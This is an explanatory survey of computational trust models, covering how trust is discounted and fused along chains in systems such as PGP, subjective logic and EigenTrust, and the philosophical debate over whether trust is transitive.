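# Trust Transitivity and Discounting in Computational Trust Models

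## How computational models represent trust

A computational trust model is a set of rules for working out how far one party should trust another, using recorded evidence from the first party's own dealings with the second and from what others report. Such rules are useful wherever strangers have to rely on one another and no common authority vouches for them, such as in encrypted email, file-sharing networks, online markets, and radio networks whose members come and go. AI agents that pass instructions and reports of approval to one another face a version of the same problem. The central question is how far A should trust C if A trusts B and B trusts C. Trust is transitive if A's trust in B and B's trust in C give A some trust in C.

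Three well-known systems represent trust for different purposes. PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) is an encryption program whose users vouch for one another. This "web of trust" helps each user decide whether a public key, the code for encrypting messages to someone, belongs to its claimed owner. Jøsang's *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* presents subjective logic, which expresses how far an individual believes a statement whose truth nobody can know for certain. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) presents EigenTrust, which helps each member, or peer, of a file-sharing network choose which other peer to download from.

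### The trust network

In the standard example, Alice is new in town and needs a car mechanic. Her colleague Bob doesn't know any mechanics, but he tells her that his friend Claire gives good advice about them. Claire recommends Eric. Alice has to decide whether to leave her car with Eric, though she has never met him or Claire.

Trust among several people can be drawn as a graph with a point for each person and an arrow for each relation of trust, such as Alice → Bob → Claire → Eric. *On Trust Models and Trust Evaluation Metrics for Ad-Hoc Networks* (Theodorakopoulos and Baras, 2006) uses a weighted directed graph in which an arrow joins two parties only if they have dealt with each other. In the example, there is no arrow from Alice to Eric, so the model has to supply one. The arrows have a direction because trust need not be mutual. Alice trusts Bob, but Bob may think little of Alice's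 judgement.

Each arrow has a trustor (the party deciding whom to trust), a target (the party whose trustworthiness is in question), a scope (the matter in which the trustor trusts the target) and a strength. All three arrows here concern car repair, so they would not help Alice choose a dentist. Working systems also restrict trust by scope. *OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Walfield, 2022), a draft specification, lets a PGP user limit trust in a certifier to email addresses in one chosen domain.

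Claire's trust in Eric to repair a car is functional trust, which is trust that a party will do a given thing well. Alice's trust in Bob and Bob's trust in Claire are referral trust, which is trust that a party will give good recommendations about who does that thing well. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) defines the two terms in nearly the same words and requires functional trust to be the last link in a chain. The distinction matters because Eric may be an excellent mechanic but a poor judge of other garages, and Claire may recommend mechanics well without knowing how to repair a car.

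*Trust Modeling and Evaluation for Ad Hoc Networks* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2004) makes the same separation for groups of wireless devices that pass along one another's data without a central administrator. It draws recommending as a dashed arrow and acting as a solid one, and each device keeps one record of how reliably its neighbours forward data and another of how well they recommend. Kamvar and colleagues use a single number for both, reasoning that a peer that supplies genuine files will probably rate other peers honestly too. This simplifies record-keeping, but it also lets a peer gain influence over ratings merely by serving good files.

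### Direct trust, derived trust and reputation

Direct trust comes from the trustor's own dealings with the target. *Trust Assessment in Online Social Networks* (2019) contrasts it with indirect trust, also called derived trust, which the trustor infers from others' recommendations. Alice's trust in Bob is direct, while any trust she develops in Claire and Eric is derived.

Sun and colleagues show how to turn a record of dealings into a number. If a device asks a neighbour to forward N packets of data and the neighbour forwards k, the obvious estimate of the neighbour's reliability is k/N. This gives two thirds for both 2 packets out of 3 and 2,000 out of 3,000, although the longer record is much better evidence. An alternative is (k + 1)/(N + 2), which follows if the device initially treats every level of reliability as equally likely. This estimate is 0.60 for the short record, 0.667 for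 the long one, and 0.5 for a neighbour with no record.

A trust value, whether direct or derived, describes one party's trust in another, so Alice's trust in Eric can differ from her neighbour's, whereas a reputation score is the same for everyone who looks it up. Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd (2007) describe the usual method, in which parties rate each other after a transaction and the system combines the ratings each party receives into a score that helps others decide whether to deal with that party in future. According to Kamvar and colleagues, the auction site eBay added up a member's ratings from the previous six months.

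Theodorakopoulos and Baras see two drawbacks in having one trusted party calculate everybody's score. That party becomes a single point of failure for every user, and a single score hides the fact that users can reasonably hold different opinions of the same target. They add that what a trust value means is separate from where it is calculated. In EigenTrust, for example, peers share the calculation without a central server, yet the result is one global value per peer. PGP users, by contrast, each reach their own verdict, starting from the people they trust.

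### Discounting and fusion

To fill in the missing arrow, a model needs a way to pass trust along a chain and a way to combine several chains.

Models handle a chain of trust by discounting, which means weighting what an intermediary says by the trust placed in that intermediary. If Claire is confident in Eric but Alice has only moderate trust in Claire, Alice should take over only part of Claire's confidence. The simplest version treats trust as a probability and multiplies the values along the chain. In *Trust transitivity in social networks* (2010), links of 0.3 and 0.6 give 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. *A Model of a Trust-based Recommendation System on a Social Network* likewise multiplies all the links on a path. In *PaTAS* (2025), which applies subjective logic to neural networks, discounting both weakens the evidence from a partly reliable source and increases the uncertainty attached to it.

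Fusion combines opinions about the same target that arrive by different routes. Suppose Alice's neighbor Dana also recommends Eric. Alice now has two trust chains that end at Eric and needs a single trust value for him.

Theodorakopoulos and Baras write discounting as ⊗ and fusion as ⊕, applying ⊗ along every chain from trustor to target and then ⊕ across the results. They point out that the same method solves familiar problems about cable networks. To find the quickest route for a message, ⊗ adds the delays along each route and ⊕ selects the smallest total. To find the route that can carry the most traffic, ⊗ selects the capacity of the narrowest link on each route, since that link limits the whole route, and ⊕ selects the largest of these capacities. The two problems use the same graph but different operations, and trust models differ from one another in much the same way.

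The choice of fusion rule affects how much Alice trusts Eric when two separate chains each give her the same moderately favourable view of him. A rule that keeps only the best chain gives her the same view as either chain alone, and so does the weighted average in one of the two models by Sun and colleagues. Their other model treats the chains as independent evidence and multiplies the odds, so two chains at a probability of 0.70 combine to about 0.84. Walfield adds the amounts, so two separate partial paths worth 60 each total 120, which is enough to authenticate a key fully. All four rules satisfy Sun and colleagues' axiom that further copies of the same recommendation from other sources must not reduce trust.

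### Per-hop decay and the ceiling rule

For chains, Sun and colleagues have a corresponding axiom that passing trust along does not increase it. If R is Alice's trust in Bob as a recommender and T is Bob's trust in a mechanic, Alice's derived trust in the mechanic can be no greater in size than the smaller of R and T. Derived trust may therefore stay level along a chain but never rise. Per-hop decay is a stricter property that requires derived trust to fall with each imperfectly trusted intermediary added to the chain.

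The product and the minimum both obey the ceiling rule, but only the product lowers trust at every hop. Suppose Alice trusts Bob at 0.8, Bob trusts Claire at 0.9, and Claire trusts Eric at 0.9. Under the product, Alice trusts Claire at 0.72 and Eric at 0.648. Under the minimum, she trusts both at 0.8.

| Alice's trust in | By product | By minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Bob | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Claire | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.80 |
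| Eric | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648 | 0.80 |

If Bob had known Eric himself and trusted him at 0.9, the product would have given Alice 0.72, but putting Claire between them lowers it to 0.648. Under the minimum, Claire makes no difference because the link from Alice to Bob is still the weakest. The gap between the two methods widens as the chain gets longer. Ten links of 0.9 give about 0.35 by product and 0.9 by minimum. Adding an intermediary whom the trustor trusts completely, at 1, leaves even the product unchanged, which is why per-hop decay is defined in terms of imperfectly trusted intermediaries.

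The minimum rule always gives the highest value that the ceiling allows. It also doesn't account for the number of weak links in a chain. A chain of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 scores the same as one of 0.8, 1 and 1, although the first has three doubtful steps and the second has only one.

The literature does not always distinguish the two properties. Theodorakopoulos and Baras write that an opinion should deteriorate along a path, but they require only that the result not exceed either link, a condition that taking the minimum would satisfy. Opinions decay in their first scheme because they chose to multiply the link values. Walfield uses the minimum. If Alice partially trusts Bob, at 60, and Bob certifies Carol's key at the full 120, the path from Alice to Carol is worth 60. Walfield treats these amounts as quantities of evidence flowing through a network and says they are not probabilities of being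 correct. One reason given is that people reason badly about probability. Another is that probabilities are poorly suited to modeling an adversary who makes no mistakes but lies when it is advantageous.

### What the strength of an arrow means

A model can represent the strength of one party's trust in another as a yes or no, or as a rank. The Linux Foundation's *PGP Web of Trust* describes certificate systems of the first type, in which anyone who trusts a central authority treats every key signed by that authority as fully valid. *Trust Values*, part of the documentation for GnuPG, a free program compatible with PGP, lists the ranks "never", "marginal", "full" and "ultimate", along with entries for keys about which the program has too little information. The ranks are ordered, but the list doesn't specify how much less trust "marginal" represents than "full".

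A probability conveys more, but it does not show how much knowledge supports it. In *Subjective Logic*, Jøsang (2013) compares a fair coin landing heads with life existing on a planet in a particular solar system, two events that might each be given a probability of 0.5. The figure for the coin rests on solid knowledge, while the figure for the planet mostly reflects ignorance. Subjective logic therefore replaces the single number with an opinion, which contains values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty that sum to one. The opinion also includes a base rate, the trust due to an arbitrary member of a community before there is any evidence about them. Theodorakopoulos and Baras address a similar concern by pairing each trust value with a confidence value.

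In EigenTrust, the strength of trust is a share of a fixed total. Each peer divides one unit of trust among the peers that have served it well, in proportion to satisfactory downloads minus unsatisfactory ones. If a peer has had ten good downloads and no bad ones from each of two others, each of the two gets 0.5. If it has had the same service from ten others, each gets only 0.1. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that these shares have "no absolute interpretation", because two equal shares may belong to two excellent peers or to two mediocre ones. Negative differences count as zero, so a peer with a bad record gets the same share as a stranger.

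A halfway value therefore means something different on each scale:

| Scale | Halfway value | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | Even odds that the target acts as hoped |
| Entropy-based trust in Sun and colleagues, from −1 to 1, where 0 is complete uncertainty | 0.5 | A probability of about 0.89 |
| EigenTrust share | 0.5 | Half of all the trust that one peer gives out |
| Trust amount in Walfield, where 120 counts as full | 60 | Partial conviction that a key belongs to its claimed owner |

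Comparing such figures across systems requires converting them first, which is impossible for shares because they no longer contain information about absolute quality. The scale also limits the choice of discounting rule. Taking the minimum requires only an order, so it works on ranks as well as on numbers. A product requires values that can be meaningfully multiplied, so labels such as "marginal" and "full" must first be assigned numbers.

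## When trust passes along a chain and when it does not

Discounting determines how much trust reaches the end of a chain, assuming that some should. Whether people accept that assumption tends to depend on what they want trust for. The designer of a reputation system wants strangers to deal with one another, so it is useful for trust to pass along a chain. The designer of a security protocol (a fixed exchange of messages by which computers establish facts such as who holds which key) wants users to trust as few parties as possible, because any party they trust could harm them.

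### Losing control of risk

In *Why isn't trust transitive?*, Christianson and Harbison (1997) argued against automatic transitivity from a security designer's point of view. They valued public-key cryptography because it can localise trust, so that a user depends only on parties she has chosen. Automatic transitivity would undo this. If Alice trusted Bob, she would also trust everyone he trusted, so Bob could add people to her trust assumptions without her consent, and sometimes without her knowledge.

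Christianson (2013) develops the argument further in *Living in an Impossible World*, starting from the premise that trust exposes Alice to risk because she needs it only where she cannot be certain. In an example Christianson borrows from Helen Nissenbaum, a woman may feel safe in a room with a psychopath shackled to the wall, but her sense of safety does not involve trust. To limit her risks, Alice must be able to stop certain statements from following from her assumptions, such as "Alice trusts Rob", where Rob is someone she believes to be an attacker. If trust is automatically transitive, that statement follows as soon as Bob decides to trust Rob. Since people often keep private whom they trust, Alice may not learn of Bob's decision until Rob has done his damage.

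In a common arrangement for distributing public keys, authority A sits at the top of a tree, with authorities B and C below it. Edwina is a client of B and wants the public key of George, a client of C. Neither A nor B knows George's key, so Edwina has to assume that B trusts A and that A trusts C. Trust therefore has to run both up and down the tree. If it is also transitive, all the authorities trust one another and every client has to trust the whole tree. Christianson considers this hopelessly risky and finds similar problems in PGP's web of trust.

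So far the argument shows only that automatic transitivity would be bad for Alice, not that trust is intransitive. A critic could reply that Bob's carelessness exposes Alice to Rob whatever rules of inference she adopts. To answer this, Christianson has to distinguish trust from similar ideas.

### Reliance, trustworthiness and jurisdiction

Reliance is transitive. In *Normative trust as an equivalence relation* (2015), the philosopher Mark Alfano gives the example of an airline passenger who relies on the pilot, who relies on the ground crew. The passenger therefore relies on the ground crew too, whether she knows it or not. Reliance does not always involve trust, however. Suppose Alice needs a security certificate for her software. Only Bob may issue it, and he leaves the testing to Carol. Alice relies on both of them. But the tests are public, so if Alice has the skill, she can repeat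 them to check whether Bob was right to issue the certificate, and she does not have to trust Carol.

This answers the critic. Bob's dealings with Rob may well expose Alice to Rob, but this means only that she relies on him. That reliance gives her a reason to check Bob's work or go elsewhere, and she would overlook that reason if her rules implied that she already trusted Rob.

Trust also may not pass along a chain when work is delegated. In *Transitivity in Trust*, Falcone and Castelfranchi imagine that John trusts Mary to organise a scientific meeting. Mary hands registration to Peter, so John now relies on Peter too. But this may work only because Mary steps in whenever Peter falls short, in which case John would be unwise to hire Peter directly.

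Trust also differs from a belief that someone is trustworthy. Alice may think Bob entirely trustworthy but never trust him with anything because she has no need to. She may also trust him despite doubting him, because she has no alternative or an insurer has agreed to cover her losses. Christianson acknowledges that many others disagree, including the philosopher Russell Hardin, who treats trust as a belief in trustworthiness. The probability scales described earlier are close to Hardin's view. A derived value of 0.72 for Carol is an estimate of how likely she is to behave well, but whether Alice should rely on Carol also depends on what Alice could lose and what else she could do.

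Jurisdiction is the power to make something true by saying it. If Bob is in charge of allocating keys, his statement "Alice, your key is K" makes K her key. By contrast, Alice trusts Bob when she believes something because he said it, whether or not his saying it makes it true. Jurisdiction does not pass to whoever repeats the statement. A clerk who tells Alice that Bob has given her key K is only reporting what Bob did, and the report may be wrong. The same is true of an AI agent that reports an approval.

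### A tempting proof and where it fails

To test whether trust is transitive, Christianson models it as a rule of inference and then splits the rule in two:

- A trusts B about X: if A believes that B says X, then A believes X.
- A trusts B's competence about X: if A believes that B believes X, then A believes X.
- A trusts B's honesty about X: if A believes that B says X, then A believes that B believes X.

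The rule applies only to statements X within some agreed range. Trust combines honesty and competence. If Bob says X, Alice can infer that he believes X because he is honest, and then believe X herself because he is competent.

Now suppose that Alice trusts both Bob's competence and his honesty about X, and knows that Bob trusts Carol about X. Carol tells Alice X. It seems possible to prove that Alice should believe her:

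1. Alice believes that Carol says X.
2. If Bob knew what Alice knows, he too would believe that Carol says X.
3. Bob trusts Carol about X, so he would then believe X.
4. Alice trusts Bob's competence about X, so she should believe X.

If this proof worked, Alice would have to believe Carol whenever Bob does, and so would trust her. But the proof never uses the assumption that Bob is honest. It would hold even if he were a habitual liar, which suggests that something is wrong.

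Christianson shows the fault with a counterexample. Carol holds the backup key to Bob's cloud account. While Bob is offline, Carol learns that she is about to suffer a fatal loss of power. She can broadcast the key, which keeps it available to Bob but lets everyone else have it, or destroy it, which keeps it secret but leaves Bob without it. Bob's security policy, which Carol knows and Alice does not, specifies whether availability or secrecy matters more. Carol then asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is 281478a6f9032e49. Alice believes that this is the key, but Bob knows that a message in this form means Carol has destroyed it.

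Let X be the statement that Bob's key is 281478a6f9032e49. Alice believes that Carol says X, so step 1 holds. Step 2 fails because Carol's saying X to Alice does not mean that Bob would understand her to be saying X to him. If Bob heard about the message, he would conclude instead that the key was gone. Alice is deceived even though Carol has done exactly what Bob trusted her to do and Bob has said nothing to Alice.

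Christianson gives two reasons why trust can fail to pass along a chain. The first is reticence, which here includes both concealing beliefs and deceiving people about them. The second is that trust is intensional, meaning that it depends on how a thing appears to the person trusting it, not just on what the thing is. The Greeks called Venus Heosphoros when it appeared as the morning star and Hesperos when it appeared as the evening star. Someone who didn't know these were the same planet could trust one and not the other. *A Logic of Knowledge and Justifications, with an Application to Computational Trust* (2024) builds this idea into a formal system in which an agent can trust one program but not another, even if the two are provably the same.

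The backup-key case depends on a secret code, which is unusual, but a single exception is enough to refute a proof that claims to hold in every case. The case doesn't show how often trust fails to pass along real chains. Christianson also leaves a way for trust to pass. His suggested repair is to count only what Bob says to Alice. Alice may then also assume that Bob would say to her what he says to Carol, which would be reasonable if Bob had made a public announcement.

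Christianson's rules also let trust pass through a recommendation, which matters more for trust networks. A recommendation requires Bob to say something, which he never does in the failed proof. Christianson allows X to be a statement about other people's trust, such as "Carol is trustworthy about cars". If Alice trusts Bob on that matter and he says it, she believes it and then has grounds to believe what Carol tells her about cars. This requires no rule of transitivity, because Alice is only applying her trust in Bob to a statement about Carol. Trust in Bob on statements of that kind is referral trust.

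Alice must still consent in this account, because she decides which of Bob's statements to accept. *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises* (2009) reaches a similar view by describing agents by the promises they make. In a chain, each agent agrees to trust only the one before it, not those further back. An intermediary that has not promised to pass on an accurate value is free to alter it.

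*Computational trust as intuitionistic knowledge* (2026) seems to take the opposite position, since one of its two core principles is "trust begets trust". In its logic, anyone who trusts that they trust a statement also trusts the statement. But the logic has a single trust operator, with no label for whose trust it represents, so this result concerns one party's reasoning about itself. The corresponding rule for two people would be that Alice trusts a statement whenever she trusts that Bob trusts it. Alice would need some confidence in Bob's judgement for this to hold, as the competence rule requires.

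### Two conditions for a valid chain

Jøsang and his co-authors agree that trust is not automatically transitive, but hold that it can pass along a chain under two conditions. The last link must be functional trust and all earlier links referral trust, and all the links must have the same scope.

Their standard example of a chain that fails involves childcare and car repair. Alice trusts Bob to look after her child, and Bob trusts Eric to repair his car. Nobody would conclude that Alice should trust Eric with her child, or even with her car. This chain breaks both conditions at once, so it helps to vary it:

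| Alice trusts Bob to | Bob trusts Eric to | Is Alice's link referral trust? | Do the links share a scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| look after her child | repair cars | No | No |
| look after her child | look after children | No | Yes |
| recommend childminders | repair cars | Yes | No |
| recommend mechanics | repair cars | Yes | Yes |

Only the bottom row is a valid chain. The case in which Bob and Eric both look after children is the most debatable, because a good childminder can probably recognise another. Falcone and Castelfranchi discuss a similar chain, in which John trusts Mary to organise scientific meetings and Mary trusts Peter to do the same. They find it plausible that John should trust Peter, but only if he also believes that Mary is as good at evaluating organisers as she is at organising. They consider this belief reasonable but not necessary, and it becomes much less reasonable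 when the tasks differ. A patient who trusts her doctor but knows that garages keep swindling him has no reason to take his advice about mechanics.

They also object that Jøsang's model, as they read it, considers only whether the recommender is sincere, although a sincere recommender may judge the task badly. Christianson's rules also distinguish honesty from competence, and Alice needs both from Bob.

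The condition on scope leaves some room for judgement. In an example from *Argument Schemes for Reasoning about Trust* (Parsons, Atkinson and colleagues, 2014), Bob recommends Camilla as a judge of restaurants. It would be sensible to follow her advice about bars too, since the subjects are close, but not about where to have a car serviced.

Parsons and colleagues avoid the word "transitivity". A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds from A to B and from B to C, it also holds from A to C, as "taller than" does. In a valid trust chain, Alice trusts Bob to recommend and Bob trusts Eric to repair, which are two different relations. Jøsang's conditions therefore describe an inference from two kinds of trust, and they are compatible with Christianson's conclusion that trust as such is not transitive.

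Longer chains bring back some of the difficulty. When Alice asks Bob about mechanics and he sends her to Claire, who recommends Eric, Claire is judging a mechanic but Bob is judging an adviser. Using "referral trust" for both Alice's trust in Bob and Bob's trust in Claire treats these two skills as one. A person who is good at picking mechanics may be poor at picking people who pick mechanics, and each extra intermediary adds another judgment about an adviser.

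### The garage that likes Bob

Christianson describes a short chain of trust that still causes trouble. Bob takes his car to Carol's garage and gets excellent service. Alice trusts Bob to recommend a garage, and he recommends Carol's. Neither Alice nor Bob takes into account that Carol looks after Bob's car so well because she is attracted to him. Alice gets a worse deal, even though Bob was right to trust Carol and was honest with Alice.

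This chain satisfies both of Jøsang's conditions. Alice's link to Bob is referral trust, Bob's link to Carol is functional trust, and both concern servicing cars. A narrower scope could exclude the chain by treating servicing Bob's car and servicing Alice's car as different scopes, but it would also exclude almost every other recommendation, since people mostly recommend garages based on their experience with their own cars. One could also argue that Alice should have trusted Bob's referral less because he has turned out to be a poor recommender. That is fair if he makes the mistake regularly, but less helpful the first time, when he may have no bad recommendations on record.

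The conditions leave out the reason for Carol's good behaviour. Falcone and Castelfranchi divide trust into the beliefs that the other party is able to do the task, that they are willing to do it, and that circumstances will allow it. Carol's ability is much the same whoever owns the car, but her willingness depends on her relationship with the customer. Falcone and Castelfranchi therefore propose that Alice should take over Bob's trust only if Carol's reasons for serving him well apply to Alice too. If Carol does good work because she wants to be paid, that reason applies to Alice, who can expect good work as well. The same is true of someone who helps all needy people out of charity, provided that Alice is in need. Affection, gratitude and duty to a superior usually do not carry over to Alice, because they are directed at a particular person.

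Carol may even be reliable because Bob trusts her. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that people sometimes work harder because a particular person depends on them. Bob can reasonably take that into account when deciding whether to rely on Carol, but she might not work harder for Alice.

An undated blog post, *The transitivity of trust*, suggests that this is the normal situation among friends. If a friend has a one per cent chance of betraying a secret, and the friend's friend has the same chance of betraying the friend, multiplying the chances of loyalty gives a risk of about two per cent, but people act as though the risk were a good deal higher. The post suggests that friends are unusually reliable towards each other because they expect to go on dealing with each other, while a friend's friend has no such incentive towards a stranger. Friends who recommend their friends are therefore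 generalising from a biased sample. The post presents this as a guess and offers no data, but it closely fits the garage case, where Bob has seen how Carol treats him and has little idea how she treats anyone else.

Jøsang later moved away from fixed rules for passing trust along. Jøsang, Ažderska and Marsh (2012), in *Trust Transitivity and Conditional Belief Reasoning*, call all the mathematical operators proposed for trust transitivity "ad hoc" and expect any simple one to predict human trust poorly. They propose treating a recommendation as evidence for or against a hypothesis about the target, which works better in Carol's case. Suppose Alice thinks that half of all garages serve strangers well, and that Bob would praise 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. By Bayes' rule, his praise raises the probability that Carol's garage is good for Alice from 0.5 to 0.45/0.55, or about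 0.82. If Alice then learns that Carol likes Bob, she should expect him to praise the garage whether or not it serves strangers well, say with a probability of 0.9. The probability then goes back to 0.5, because his praise is no longer evidence about how the garage would treat her, even though she trusts Bob as much as before. The drawback is that she needs to know, or at least suspect, why Bob got such good service.

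### The case for transitivity

In *Normative trust as an equivalence relation*, Alfano defends transitivity as a standard that trust should meet. Alfano accepts that people do trust someone who trusts a person they distrust, but argues that trust is then not functioning as it should. Suppose you tell a friend your secrets, and the friend confides in a sibling whom you distrust. If you find out that the sibling hears everything, you will stop telling your friend certain things. A client who learns that her contractor has passed part of a job to someone she distrusts will react similarly.

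In *A note on the topology of trust* (2016), Alfano gives two reasons why Alice should extend her trust to people Bob trusts. First, people who are competent at something are usually better than average at judging that competence in others, as pianists are at judging other pianists. Second, if Bob wishes Alice well, he would be unlikely to recommend someone he expected to betray her. Alfano calls the resulting reason pro tanto, meaning that it carries some weight but other reasons may outweigh it.

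Conversely, if Alice is sure that Carol is untrustworthy but Bob trusts Carol, Alice has grounds for trusting Bob less. Alfano's examples come from the 2016 US presidential campaign. One delegate for Bernie Sanders came round to Hillary Clinton because Sanders trusted her, while other Sanders supporters booed him for endorsing her.

The argument from competence supports moving from trusting someone to do a task to trusting that person's recommendations about it, a step that Jøsang's first condition rules out. The argument is a reasonable rule of thumb, and it explains why a childminder who recommends another childminder seems believable. The argument from goodwill is weaker. It shows that Bob means well by Alice, and Alfano infers that the person Bob trusts will act in keeping with Bob's goodwill. The garage case is a counterexample, because Bob recommended Carol out of goodwill towards Alice,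 but his goodwill gave Carol no reason to take care over Alice's car.

Alfano's fullest treatment, *The Topology of Communities of Trust*, comes closer to the critics' position. It suggests that literal transitivity is feasible only in small communities, typically of three to fifteen people, whose members all know one another. Larger groups need what Alfano calls vicarious trust. Alice trusts Carol vicariously through Bob if she trusts Bob in some matter, Bob trusts Carol in it, and Alice also trusts Bob's judgement about whom to trust in it. The last requirement is equivalent to referral trust. Alfano also tests whether Alice would still trust Carol if she got to know her. If not, Bob has extended Alice's trust further than she would have allowed.

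Both sides agree that it is possible to trust someone without trusting everyone they trust, but they disagree about whether trust should be transitive. Alfano thinks that trust should ideally be transitive, run in both directions, and include trust in oneself. A relation with all three properties divides people into groups in which everyone trusts everyone. This closely resembles the state of the certification tree, which Christianson regards as a disaster. A group of close friends who can watch and correct one another may reasonably aim for such trust, but it would be reckless for Edwina, who has never met most of the authorities in the tree and cannot see whom they trust.

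Some arrangements make transitivity safer by changing what passes along the chain. Alfano describes vouching, in which Bob makes himself accountable to Alice if Carol lets her down. Christianson mentions a related scheme called Trust* and considers it genuinely transitive. Its parties underwrite one another's conduct, much as an insurer would. With such a guarantee, Alice does not need to believe Carol is trustworthy, because someone else has agreed to bear the loss.

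### When a chain should carry no trust

Parsons and colleagues break the decision to trust someone on another person's word into six yes-or-no questions, such as whether the intermediary is trustworthy as a source of referrals. They leave open whether a "no" should block the inference or merely count as one argument against it. Blocking it is safer where a mistake would be serious, and it isn't unfair to Carol, because Alice doesn't come to distrust her as a result. Alice just relies on the base rate or any evidence of her own.

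On that policy, and with the cases above added to the questions, Alice should derive no trust in Carol from Bob if any of the following is true:

- Bob has not told Alice that he trusts Carol, and she is only guessing at what he would believe.
- Alice has not agreed to take Bob's word about whom to trust, or has already ruled Carol out on other grounds. If she has ruled Carol out, she should also think again about Bob.
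- Alice trusts Bob to do the task himself but has no evidence that he judges other people's work well. In a longer chain, this test applies to every intermediary.
- The links concern different matters, and skill in one says little about skill in the other.
- Carol treats Bob well for reasons that would not extend to Alice, such as affection, gratitude or his rank.
- Alice is going by something that Carol said to somebody else, or that may have a private meaning.
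- Alice cannot confirm that the party she is dealing with is the Carol whom Bob meant. This is a particular danger online, where an attacker can easily adopt a new name.
- Misplaced trust in Carol would cost Alice more than she can afford to lose.
- The chain of referrals is longer than a limit that Alice set in advance.

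## Why trust decays with each intermediary, and which rules avoid it

Trust may still decrease along a chain that passes all of those tests. How much it decreases depends on what happens when an intermediary fails. The easiest case to calculate is a message passed from person to person, such as Claire's verdict on a garage reaching Alice through several friends.

### Two ways for a relay to fail

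Suppose each of n friends passes the message on faithfully with probability p and otherwise conveys nothing. The message reaches Alice only if every friend passes it on, so if their lapses are independent, it reaches her with probability pⁿ.

Now suppose the message is a yes or no, and a relay who fails reverses it. Let q be the chance that the message is correct when it reaches a relay. It leaves him correct if it arrived correct and he kept it, or if it arrived wrong and he reversed it, so the new chance is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Subtracting 1/2 gives (2p − 1)(q − 1/2), so each relay multiplies the difference between this chance and 1/2 by 2p − 1. The message starts out correct, which makes the initial difference 1/2, so after n relays the chance that it is correct is 1/2 + (2p − 1)ⁿ/2.

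With p = 0.9, the two formulas give:

| Relays | Failing relays convey nothing: chance that the message arrives | Failing relays reverse it: chance that it arrives correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

After twenty relays, the chance of arrival is 0.12 and the chance of a correct answer is 0.51. The chance of arrival tends to zero because a lost message is never recovered. The chance of a correct answer tends to a half because a second reversal undoes the first, and because a yes-or-no answer unrelated to the original is still right half the time by luck.

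Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a more general formula in his 1814 essay on probability, which Earman reprints in *Hume's Abject Failure*. Someone draws one number from an urn containing N of them, and a chain of witnesses passes it on. A witness who fails names one of the other numbers at random. In modern notation, the chance that the last report is correct is 1/N + (1 − 1/N)(p − (1 − p)/(N − 1))ⁿ. With two numbers in the urn, this is the formula for reversals. It approaches pⁿ as N grows, because a wrong report is almost never corrected by accident. For any N, the chance sinks towards 1/N as the chain lengthens, which is Alice's chance of guessing the number without any witnesses.

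### Relaying cannot add information

Relaying a report cannot add information about the fact it describes. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a general result in information theory that applies to chains of reports. Let X be the fact, Y an early report of it, and Z a later report that depends on X only through Y. Then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), where I measures, in bits, how much information one quantity gives about another.

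If Alice starts with even odds on a yes-or-no question, an answer certain to be correct gives her one bit of information. An answer with a chance q of being correct gives her 1 − H(q) bits, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) is the entropy, a measure of the uncertainty that remains. If each relay reverses 10% of answers, one hop leaves about 0.53 bits, two leave 0.32, three leave 0.20 and five leave 0.08. Relays who lose 10% of messages do far less damage. Five of them leave 0.59 bits, provided that Alice can tell silence from an answer. Losses do less damage because Alice knows when she has no answer, although the table makes reversals look like the milder fault.

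The inequality allows the two sides to be equal, so it guarantees only the ceiling rule. Ten relays who repeat everything perfectly lose no information. A relay who always reverses the message loses none either if Alice knows he does this, since she can reverse it back. If Alice only cares what Claire said about the garage, it also doesn't matter if a friend misremembers what Claire was wearing, as long as he never misremembers what she said. Strict decay requires some information to remain and each link to have some chance of losing or changing the answer in a way that Alice cannot undo.

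The inequality also assumes that a relay knows nothing about the matter except what the previous one told him. If Bob has used Eric's garage himself, he can correct a garbled report or add to it. He is then a second source as well as a relay, and the limit does not apply to what he adds.

### Two sets of axioms

In *Information theoretic framework of trust modeling and evaluation for ad hoc networks*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2006) published the journal version of a theory that bases trust on entropy. Their 2004 report sets out four axioms. Under Axiom 1, trust measures certainty. If the trustor thinks the target will act as hoped with probability p, her trust is 1 − H(p) when p is at least 0.5 and H(p) − 1 when it is lower. The bit counts above are therefore also trust values on this scale. Axiom 2 is the ceiling rule, which Sun and colleagues compare to the limit on information. Axiom 3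 covers repeated recommendations from different sources, and Axiom 4 requires that recommendations that trace back to one source produce no more trust than those from independent sources.

None of the four axioms requires trust to fall at every hop. The decay comes from the two rules that Sun and colleagues propose for chains. The first multiplies the trust values. A link with a probability of 0.9 has a trust value of 0.53, so two such links give 0.28 and three give 0.15. The second applies the formula for reversing relays to the probabilities, which gives trust values of 0.32 for two links and 0.20 for three. Both rules satisfy all four axioms, which don't specify how fast trust decays.

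Sun and colleagues chose the reversal formula because a trustor doesn't know how the target will behave if the recommender turns out to be wrong, not because they had seen recommenders reverse the truth. To fill this gap, they required that a recommender about whom the trustor knows nothing (p = 0.5) should leave her knowing nothing about the target. Only one value for the missing probability meets this requirement, and it is the one that a recommender who reverses the truth would produce.

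The reversal formula makes sense if p is the chance that the recommendation is right. If p is instead the chance that the recommender knows anything about the matter, the trustor should fall back on the base rate when the recommender knows nothing. With a base rate of 0.5, two links of 0.9 then give 0.86, compared with 0.82 under the reversal formula.

The reversal formula also needs a safeguard. Suppose Alice thinks Bob's recommendations are right only 10% of the time, and Bob gives Carol a 10% chance of behaving well. The formula then gives Carol an 82% chance, because it treats a bad rating from a probable liar as evidence in her favour. An attacker who knew this could win trust for an accomplice by rating her badly. Sun and colleagues therefore ignore recommendations from anyone whose trust value is not positive, except when a bad recommender's behaviour is predictable.

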